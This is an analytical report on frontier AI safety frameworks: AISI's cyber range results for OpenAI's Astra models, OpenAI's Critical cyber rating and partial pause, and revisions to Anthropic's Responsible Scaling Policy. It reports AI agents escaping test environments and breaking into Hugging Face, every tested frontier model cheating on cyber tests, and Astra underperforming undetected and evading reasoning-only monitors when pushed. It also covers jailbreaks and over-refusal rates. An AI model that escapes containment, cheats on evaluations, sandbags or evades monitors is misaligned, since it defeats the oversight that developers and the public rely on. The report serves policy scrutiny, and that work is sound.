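The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. The corporate, management and research systems are separate from one another. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, and protective software runs on the computers. AISI did not plant a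 way in. Each model started with a connection to the network but no account on it, and its only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Sol failed every run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, a figure from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

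Even in a small sample, twelve successes out of twelve is good evidence of a high success rate. A model with a true success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve runs. But every run took place on the same network, so the study is closer to one observation than to twelve as evidence about other companies' networks.

AISI had to switch off the cyber safeguards to test the models' capabilities, so the study can't show whether a member of the public could use the released models to attack a real company.

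A more serious limit is that no person or AI system responded to intrusions, though protective software ran automatically. A typical attack lasted 15 hours, which would have given a security team time to notice it, but the study can't show whether one would have. In Irregular's tests of evasion, which presumably concern avoiding detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Astra's large advantage over Sol may therefore not extend to evasion, the skill that matters most against active defenders.

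AISI also misconfigured a router when setting up the range, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The study is therefore good evidence that the models can take over a protected network once they can reach its internal systems, but weaker evidence that they can reach them from outside. In the models' favour, real networks contain mistakes too, and finding them is part of an attacker's job. Sol failed even though it presumably had the same advantage.

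Some other differences from a real company made the attack easier. AISI had turned off some of Windows' built-in protections, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. Other differences made it harder, because the network had no neglected old machines and no real employees. Dogwood, the invented model that gets into companies partly by deceiving staff, would have nobody to deceive on Zero Energy, so it could fail the test and still be dangerous to an ordinary business.

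AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating of both models, which seems right. The models had only a broad goal, and Zorz reports that they did their own security research and devised new techniques, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Calling the target "hardened" is more debatable, given the missing protections, but it was much better defended than the networks in AISI's previous tests.

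### From April to December

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. The attack would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of the model soon finished it in 6 of 10.

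Within eight months, the best result on AISI's ranges went from 3 successes in 10 on a weak network to 12 in 12 on a strong one. The two results aren't directly comparable, because both the model and the network changed. But Sol was tested on both ranges, and The Decoder reports that it nearly completed The Last Ones and never solved Zero Energy. The newer range must be considerably harder, so the improvement is real and probably larger than it looks from the two success rates.

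AISI had expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). It has also had to revise its forecasts of the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and newer models then beat that projection as well.

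### Scores that mislead

Zero Energy shows how quickly a cyber test can become too easy. Sol never solved it and the next model always did, so AISI got no results in between. AISI can still use it to compare future models by speed and cost, but no longer by whether they succeed. OpenAI had already retired the puzzles and one other test that it used to identify High models, because recent models had saturated them. As with the question sets in biology, to rule out the next level, a developer needs a test that its model can fail.

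A model may also fail because testers gave it too few tokens. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens for its February estimate, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million. Under the February limit, testers would have stopped a typical Zero Energy run about 3% of the way through and might have concluded that the network was safe. Zorz reports that AISI thinks better software around the model, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve even the December results.

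Models can also distort their scores by cheating. In July, AISI reported that all five of the frontier models it had tested for cyber ability tried to cheat (discussed in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated*, 2026). If testers miss the cheating, they will overestimate the model's skill. OpenAI guards against this in ExploitGym, a set of 869 exercises on known flaws, by having a second AI system check that the model used the intended flaw.

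The opposite danger is that a model deliberately does badly on a test. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in tests without being detected. OpenAI has not reported that Astra did this without being pushed, and deliberate underperformance can't explain a high score. But the possibility weakens any future claim that a model is safe because it scored low.

More realistic tests are also riskier to run. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July were working on ExploitGym at the time. OpenAI now uses a version of ExploitGym that stays offline, which is safer but gives the model fewer of the resources a real attacker would have.

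### A company grading its own model

OpenAI chose most of the tests for Astra, ran the decisive trials itself and decided what the results meant. It also changed how it scored one public benchmark after finding the original scoring unreliable, and reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers. The change was probably an improvement, but it shows how much control a developer has over its own scores. OpenAI hasn't named the browser or the operating system, because some users may not yet have installed the fixes. That is a good reason for secrecy, but outsiders can't repeat the trials without those details.

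There is less reason to distrust this rating, because it led to stricter safeguards and delay for OpenAI. It may also have brought some publicity by marking the model as exceptionally good at security work in customers' eyes, but the drawbacks were probably larger.

A future model that OpenAI places just below Critical would deserve more suspicion, because outsiders would have to take the company's word for what its model failed to do. National security practitioners have a similar concern, according to a survey covered in *Government lacks ability to verify AI labs’ claims, experts say* (Geller, 2026). Irregular's early access to GPT-6 Astra helped, and so did AISI's study, although AISI published it three months after the model's release.

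OpenAI could make its next rating easier to check by deciding before the tests how many hardened systems count as "many" and letting an outside body choose the systems. Amazon's researchers took a similar step in biology when they set their decision rule before the trial. The systems could stay secret until their makers had fixed the flaws, as long as the outside body could confirm afterwards how many the model had broken into.

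## What a company must do when a line is crossed

Once a company decides that a model has crossed a threshold, its if-then commitment takes effect. The possible responses range from watching users more closely, which burdens the company fairly little, to halting development, which could make it lose its lead over rivals. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest, with the thresholds at which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy call for each.

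| Response | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| More monitoring | High: one of three ways to show that misuse safeguards are good enough | Both weapons thresholds, to spot attempts to defeat the safeguards |
| Classifiers | High: an example of such monitoring, not a requirement | Both weapons thresholds |
| Trusted access | High: another of the three ways | Both weapons thresholds, as exemptions from the classifiers |
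| Security for model weights | High, from development onwards | Both weapons thresholds |
| Limited release | An option if safeguards fall short | No threshold requires it |
| No release | High, until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | No unconditional promise |
| Halt to development | Critical, until OpenAI has specified safeguards of a Critical standard | No unconditional promise |

The order is approximate. A good monitoring team can prevent more harm than a poor classifier, and weight security is hard to compare with the measures above it because it protects against theft of the model weights rather than misuse by customers.

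OpenAI mostly promises a result. Before it releases a model at High, it has to conclude that severe harm is sufficiently unlikely, using any mix of three arguments: that users can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitors will catch misuse before it does too much damage, or that the people with access are trustworthy. The framework lists measures that might support each argument, but OpenAI warns against treating them as a checklist. Anthropic names the measures it will keep in place, though it reserves the right to swap them for equally robust ones. OpenAI's approach leaves more room for better safeguards, while Anthropic's is easier to check because an auditor could find out whether a particular classifier was running.

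The duties also start at different times. At High, OpenAI must have security controls while it develops a model and misuse safeguards before it releases the model outside the company. Before widely deploying a model that is at High for cyberattacks inside the company, OpenAI must also guard against the model acting on its own. At Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model. Anthropic promises to maintain its weapons protections without tying them to a particular stage.

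A duty that starts at release does not address harm a model causes during testing. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the July break-in at Hugging Face, but the agents responsible were running in an internal test without those safeguards.

Anthropic's promises to delay development and deployment concern models that could automate AI research. They apply only if Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all the competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk. Some other companies make firmer promises, at least on paper. Most of the policies in METR's survey state conditions for halting development.

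### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

Under its current policy, Anthropic will maintain or improve on its four-layer AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for models that cross the known-weapons threshold. It first activated these protections in May 2025.

Classifiers are the main day-to-day safeguard. They block conversations that would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and they must be at least as robust as Anthropic's first set, the Constitutional Classifiers.

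Access controls determine who can get past the classifiers. A vaccine researcher may need answers that a classifier would block, so Anthropic exempts some trusted users. However, the classifiers don't protect against anyone who obtains an exemption dishonestly.

The third layer is a continuing search for jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request so that the safeguards fail. Anthropic uses red-teaming, pays outsiders who report weaknesses, and gathers intelligence about real attackers. It needs these methods because attackers adapt, and it says it can't guarantee that its protections will always be good enough.

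Security controls protect the model weights from theft. The policy doesn't list them, but its industry-wide recommendations give one example of a precaution against opportunistic theft, which is central control over the outside applications and software updates that staff install.

If a model crosses the novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic promises to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across more kinds of use. It also promises to identify the most worrying routes to a new weapon and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them.

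### Stolen weights

The first three layers work only while the model runs on computers that Anthropic controls. Someone who stole the model would have no account to ban and could retrain it to stop refusing requests. Only the security layer protects against theft, and Anthropic designed it to stop only some thieves.

The same month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all "sophisticated insiders" from the threats its security standard must cover. The earlier text explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated, state-compromised insiders. Anthropic explains in the policy's changelog that the danger from known weapons comes from many people getting an unguarded model. It says this is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (one that works on many different requests) than through theft, and that relatively few employees could carry out such a theft.

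This is a reasonable claim about which event is likelier, but it leaves out how their consequences differ. A company can fix a jailbreak once it finds out about it, but it can't take back stolen weights. A thief who posted the weights online would also give a model without safeguards to the large numbers of people Anthropic worries about. The small number of capable employees is not very reassuring either, because one would be enough.

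The argument is weaker still for novel weapons, where the danger comes from a few well-resourced teams. A team with millions of dollars might well try to bribe an employee to get a model like Cedar, the invented model that replaces a world-leading specialist. Anthropic seems to accept that this threat calls for better security, since it recommends that the industry adopt protection for this threshold roughly in line with SL4, the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. But the recommendation is not part of Anthropic's own plan, and Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry recommendations on its own. Under the current policy, a model could cross the novel-weapons threshold and get stronger safeguards against misuse by customers while its security against theft stayed the same.

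OpenAI's security standard for High models covers attackers both inside and outside the company. It calls for measures such as strict limits on who can access a model and approval by several people for changes to critical systems. But OpenAI doesn't specify how capable an attacker the standard must stop, so it is hard to tell which of the two companies promises more.

### Astra from July to September 2026

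OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best publicly documented case of a company responding to its highest threshold. It began in July, before OpenAI suspected that Astra might be Critical.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused work in its research clusters that let a frontier model run code or use tools that reached the internet. It then decided case by case what could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for the latest models the company intended to release.

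On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, which included isolated test environments, limits on network access and encryption of the weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI was already having trouble with containment. *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) counts at least three escapes from the company's test environments over three weeks.

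On 18 August, OpenAI reported that the two-week pause was over but its largest planned training run was still on hold. Some training and testing of Astra met the new requirements, while "a significant number" of workloads remained paused.

According to OpenAI, the new monitoring uses detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the work if they can't. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour after the system first detects it. That is less than the five hours or more that GPT-6.2 Astra needed to take over AISI's test network, but long enough to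 steal a file.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running it, with large differences between workloads. That percentage is relative to the models being monitored, not to the company's total computing power, but monitoring is still a considerable expense.

On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra, under its new safety and security requirements. It continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

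On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical, based on its own and outside tests. In the same announcement, it judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

On 3 September, 27 days after the first warning and two days after the finding, OpenAI released Astra with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted.

### How well the response fits the framework

If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI's policy is to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI never halted all development of Astra, only the work that fell short of its new controls.

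The first of two defenses is that until 1 September OpenAI had found only that it couldn't rule out Critical. The framework requires additional safeguards and "extreme caution" for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, but the instruction to halt appears only beside the threshold itself. On this reading, a partial pause was enough in August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as something the framework required, and Constantin also judged that the steps followed OpenAI's rules. That seems right for a model that might be Critical, but it doesn't settle what OpenAI had to do once it knew the model was Critical.

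The other defence is that the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified the safeguards. By 18 August it had defined stronger security requirements, and if those amounted to a Critical standard, it had no duty to halt on 1 September. OpenAI probably understands its own rule this way. But outsiders can't check whether the requirements amounted to a Critical standard, because the framework's appendices describe only a High standard, and OpenAI's statements in August and September list many measures without giving the standard those measures had to meet.

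OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August it was still planning the update, and two weeks later Astra was officially Critical. The 2025 statement was not a promise, but the update was the natural place to define the missing standard.

The instruction is also weaker than it sounds, because it requires safeguards to be "specified", not implemented. A company could write them down, resume development the same afternoon and build them later. OpenAI went further and kept individual workloads paused until they complied, which fits the rule's purpose better than the rule's own wording does. Overall, OpenAI acted much as a reader of the framework would have hoped, except that it didn't fully stop development or publish a standard.

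Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. But the slowdown can't be credited entirely to the threshold. OpenAI's September account links the two-week training pause to the Hugging Face break-in, and a company with no framework might also have paused after such an embarrassing incident.

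### What Astra's users can get

Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners, whom OpenAI calls "alpha testers", would get Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities at first. A wider group of defenders would get access later through Daybreak Blue, part of OpenAI's trusted access programme. Organisations apply for their teams, individuals verify their identity, and individual members must turn on extra account security.

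The level of access makes an enormous difference to what the model will do. OpenAI measured how often Astra completed several kinds of security work under ordinary access and under Daybreak Blue:

| Type of work | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Authorised practice attacks | 7.4% | 76.9% |

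Daybreak Blue users also got all the help they asked for with finding, analysing and patching flaws. But they got full answers to only 3.5% of a separate set of unrestricted cyber requests, so safeguards still apply to them.

OpenAI thus protects the public partly by deciding whom to trust, which makes a trusted account valuable to a criminal. OpenAI includes compromised accounts in its threat model. It also faces commercial pressure to widen access. According to Fortune, OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so each delay in admitting customers costs it money.

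For everyone else, the first safeguard is Astra's refusal to help. On a set of prompts written to trick OpenAI's models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the released product, a fast classifier also flags conversations about biology or hacking, and a slower model checks them and blocks dangerous answers. Four private firms tested the safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and it added protections against them. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, so it aims to make them hard to find.

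The released version of Astra also has a monitor that looks for actions outside the model's instructions and can pause or end a task. The monitor runs alongside Astra but doesn't check each action beforehand, so harm can occur before it intervenes. Its effectiveness depends heavily on the information it can access. In one test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy. A monitor with access only to the model's written reasoning caught it less often when Astra had information about the monitoring. A monitor that also had access to the model's actions caught every successful attack.

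Stronger safeguards also stop some legitimate work. The nonprofit SecureBio tested Astra's biological safeguards and found that they refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought a model should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol. The share of harmless requests that got through fell from 99% to 95.3%. For most users, that is a small drawback compared with the benefit of refusing many more dangerous requests, but a biologist who asks a hundred harmless questions a week might notice about four more refusals.

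### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic makes a similar distinction between users by selling one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos lacks the full set of those safeguards, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for it. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of version 5.2 describes both products.

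The arrangement lets most people use the model for ordinary work and lets a smaller group use more of its dangerous abilities to find software flaws or develop medicines. This is less restrictive than Anthropic's approach to the first Mythos model, which it did not release to the public.

For biology, the two products fit the policy fairly well, since ASL-3 already combines classifiers with exemptions for trusted users. Fable's cyber safeguards have no similar basis in the policy because Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so it could weaken them without crossing any line. Anthropic does promise that if a risk report describes a safeguard, it will either keep to that description or report the change. If a risk report described a cyber safeguard, this promise would make it harder for Anthropic to drop the safeguard quietly, but Anthropic could still drop it openly.

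Offering two products doesn't protect against theft, because Fable and Mythos share an underlying model and anyone who stole its weights would presumably get the abilities of both. A criminal who can't steal the weights could still try to pass as a legitimate researcher, so the arrangement also depends on careful vetting.

### Eleven months without classifiers

Anthropic's handling of its contractors shows how vetting can fail. The company pays outside workers to talk to its models through feedback platforms and rate the answers. In a risk report published on 14 August 2026, it disclosed that its biological classifiers had not run on any of the traffic through these platforms from May 2025, when it first deployed models with those safeguards, until April 2026.

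According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people had access to the models without these filters and generated about 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors did the vetting, and many had no screening that could stop even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

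The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody at Anthropic would have seen a dangerous conversation during routine monitoring.

This is a worse failure than a classifier missing a clever jailbreak. An attacker who gets past one layer of protection may still be stopped by the next, but here a single setting removed two layers at once. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had allowed lighter safeguards for internal use and for sufficiently trusted users, as long as Anthropic combined access controls with monitoring. It is hard to see how it met that standard when the contractors' conversations had no effective monitoring and the access controls were largely whatever checks the vendors chose to make.

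Anthropic later had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search every message people had sent during the period for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from red-teaming.

So few unexplained cases among 133 million exchanges make large-scale misuse unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against a single careful attacker. Sonnet 5 would probably catch someone who asked openly for help with a weapon, but it might miss someone who divided the project into innocent-looking questions. OpenAI lists this tactic among the threats its own safeguards must handle. A search after the fact also can't prevent misuse, and this one came about a year after the earliest conversations.

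### The accounts blocked in September

On 10 September, less than a month after the disclosure, McPhillips (2026) reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that Anthropic had blocked multiple accounts that had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons.

The blocks are some evidence that Anthropic's monitoring works on its ordinary products, because the company had to notice the accounts first. They are weaker evidence that anyone was building a weapon, since work that "could support" a weapon may also be legitimate research. The number of blocked accounts also doesn't show how many dangerous users Anthropic missed. A rise next year could mean more attackers, better detection or a stricter rule.

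Anthropic could act against these users because it could see what they were doing. If a contractor had asked the same questions on a feedback platform in the summer of 2025, the classifiers would not have blocked the answers, and no one would have seen the questions in a log and closed the account.

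## How companies rewrite and suspend their own lines

A company that finds one of its redlines too burdensome can avoid breaking it by rewriting the policy, or by using a clause that allows weaker safeguards when a rival behaves recklessly. The value of a promise therefore depends partly on how easily the company can change or suspend it.

### Who may amend a policy

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, propose changes to it. The board of directors approves changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors, but the Trust cannot veto them. Both the board and the Trust must approve a risk report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models. The board could remove this requirement after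 consulting the Trust, without needing its approval.

The public gets little notice of policy changes. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to update the public text before any change took effect. Under version 3.4, it may publish the new text on the day it takes effect. Anthropic also promises to record differences between versions in a changelog, but the changelog doesn't mention this change in timing.

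Holden Karnofsky, who led the February 2026 rewrite, disputes that Anthropic can revise its promises whenever it likes. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) describes a laborious process that began a year earlier. But Anthropic issued four more versions in the next four and a half months, including the one that reworded the novel-weapons threshold, so it can evidently make small but important changes quickly.

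At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework go through the same process. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, its document on legal compliance, has a separate section on updates and approval. Both documents contain the biological tiers, so OpenAI could change a tier in one without changing it in the other.

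### How to compare two versions

Anthropic keeps its old policies online and lists marked-up comparisons with the previous text for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. It lists none for versions 2.0 and 3.0, which changed the most, so readers have to compare those with the earlier text themselves.

A reader comparing versions of a policy can start with one threshold and note, for each version, what triggers it, how the company tests for it, what the company must then do, and who decides. The choice of verb matters because "we will" is a promise, whereas "we expect" and "we will strive" are not. Footnotes matter too, because Anthropic put some of its most important exceptions there. It also helps to check what the new version leaves out. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, point out that the February rewrite dropped radiological and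 nuclear risks and all references to cyber operations without explaining why. It is best to read the company's own summary of the changes last, since it will influence what a reader notices.

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of version 2.0 with a long discussion attached, preserves the 2024 wording of a footnote on insiders.

| | October 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will mitigate | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
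| Out of scope | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |

The standard now excludes insiders on the basis of sophistication alone. Anthropic calls insiders "sophisticated" if they have lasting access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, and "basic" if they have no access. The standard therefore no longer covers the employees best placed to steal a model.

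Anthropic called this "a minor revision". It took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 protections. Anthropic justified the change by the kinds of attack it considered likely, but without it the company might have had to strengthen its security, find an interim measure or delay the model. Karnofsky recalls that people disagreed about what the standard required, and thinks that stopping sophisticated employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available. He may well be right, but his account suggests that Anthropic fitted the standard to what it could achieve.

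### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to version 3.4

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First policy, with tests at fixed intervals |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Replaces prespecified tests with an overall case; broadens the competitor clause |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a higher weapons threshold; drops the promise to define each level's tests in advance |
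| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excludes more insiders from the security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Separates company plans from industry recommendations; adds risk reports and a roadmap of non-binding goals |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | States that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Rewords the novel-weapons threshold |
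| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Guarantees unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff; requires Anthropic to disclose redactions |

The first version of Anthropic's policy required the company to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with gains in efficiency. Anthropic also had to leave a safety margin below each threshold. The threshold for models that could operate and copy themselves without help had a pass mark of 50% on a type of task.

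Version 2.0 replaced the prespecified tests with what Anthropic calls an affirmative case, an overall argument that a model is far enough below a threshold. Anthropic said that tests written in advance can miss new dangers or raise false alarms, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

This is a reasonable defence, because even the fixed tests were less definite than they looked. Commenters on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* disagreed about whether the 50% mark applied to five listed tasks or to any tasks of that kind. But outsiders can at least argue about a pass mark. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether an overall case is good enough, so the critique recommends strong outside auditing.

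The same critique applies the "LeCun test", named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who doubts that AI poses catastrophic risks. A policy passes if it would make a company safe even when the people running it didn't take the danger seriously, and Version 2.0 fails. Karnofsky replies that this was never a sensible goal, because nobody yet understands the risks well enough to write such detailed rules, and because a policy does most of its good through employees who believe in it. He is probably right that such detailed rules can't be written yet. But readers outside the company can't see who believes in the policy, so they have to judge it as though the next chief executive might not believe in it.

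In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Two months later it activated ASL-3. ASL-4, the level it expected to need for more dangerous weapons capabilities, was still largely undefined, and Anthropic never published a full standard for it.

### The end of the promise to hold back

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public promise not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If the ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready, version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those failed, Anthropic would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one, or delete the model weights if it couldn't secure them. It would also pause training any equally capable model until its security was adequate.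 Anthropic expected to rarely need the harsher steps.

None of these duties remains in version 3.4. Anthropic now divides its safeguards into two columns, one for its own plans, such as keeping the ASL-3 protections, and one for industry-wide recommendations that it does not promise to follow alone.

Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's old policy had it start from demanding safeguards and allowed it to lower them if competitors fell short, whereas under the new policy it starts from a lower level and moves up if others do, or if it has a clear lead. They stress that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard, so the weaker commitments apply to future models.

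Karnofsky calls the old promises "implied unilateral commitments" and accepts that Anthropic gave people a stronger impression than it should have. "Implied" is too weak a word, because version 2.2 contains the explicit commitment "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". Its exception for reckless competitors was in a footnote to the rule on policy changes, several pages from most of the promises it qualified.

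Anthropic gives three reasons for the rewrite. Its evidence about dangerous capabilities had stayed ambiguous, so crossing a threshold did little to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had become less interested in regulating AI. And the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND says SL5, its highest security level, is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, and it deserves some credit for refusing to do that.

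Version 3.1 then added that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it considers this appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it. The company accurately described this as a clarification, since any developer can pause at any time. In the current text, Anthropic also says it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer in cases the policy doesn't cover. The wording may help an employee who argues for a pause, because no one can answer that the policy rules it out, but it contains no commitment that outsiders could hold Anthropic to.

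### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI has revised its framework less often. The first version, from December 2023, had four risk levels, and the second, from April 2025, kept only High and Critical. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, concedes that the lower levels did little in practice but argues that they helped people think about how dangerous different models were.

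On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced another rewrite of its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports the company's explanation that its models are now approaching or reaching critical thresholds that had been hypothetical in the framework. Constantin adds that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A framework that applies stronger safeguards only after a model has reached a threshold offers little protection while the company misjudges the model's abilities.

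It is also unclear who will do the work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework as of early December 2026. When it rated Astra Critical on 1 September, it still applied the April 2025 version. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from training to release but does not set new thresholds. OpenAI has thus rated a model at its highest level, delayed it and released it under a framework that it had already decided to replace. The first thing to check in the new version is whether it defines the safeguards for a Critical model, and the second is whether it moves the Critical threshold. A higher threshold could put Astra's successors below Critical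 without any change in the models.

### Clauses about competitors

Companies can also lower their requirements without rewriting their policies. The idea dates from 2023, when METR proposed such policies and suggested that a developer might continue its work if its rivals' work posed unacceptable risks and it had no other way left to stop those rivals. In a passage Karnofsky quotes, METR added that the developer should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using this exception and that its work was "no longer safe".

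Anthropic's first clause was narrower. It covered an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic would have acted only in consultation with governments. Version 2.0 extended the clause to any developer that posed a serious risk to the world because it was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small" in that case, so it might lower its own safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

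Version 3.4 has no such exception because it no longer contains the general promise that the exception limited. Instead, Appendix A describes three situations in which Anthropic would do more than its basic plan.

| Situation | What Anthropic needs to know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
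| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | A "significant effort" to match it, without necessarily delaying |

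"Highly capable" refers to Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A model that crossed only a weapons threshold would not qualify, so neither promise to delay would apply to it, but the promise to match a better safeguard still would. Williams and Freund think this last promise is valuable, and other companies could easily copy it.

Appendix A also does not cover the situation that worries Anthropic most. If three companies have highly capable models and one of them is careless, Anthropic makes no promise to delay, because it has no clear lead and not every competitor has strong safety measures. Even when Anthropic does lead, pausing uses up the lead, and the duty to delay ends once the lead is gone. Karnofsky describes this part of the policy as a signal of intentions with fairly small upsides and downsides, and points out that a company can rarely know how good its competitors'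 safeguards are.

OpenAI's clause lowers a requirement, as Anthropic's old one did. Under the framework announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

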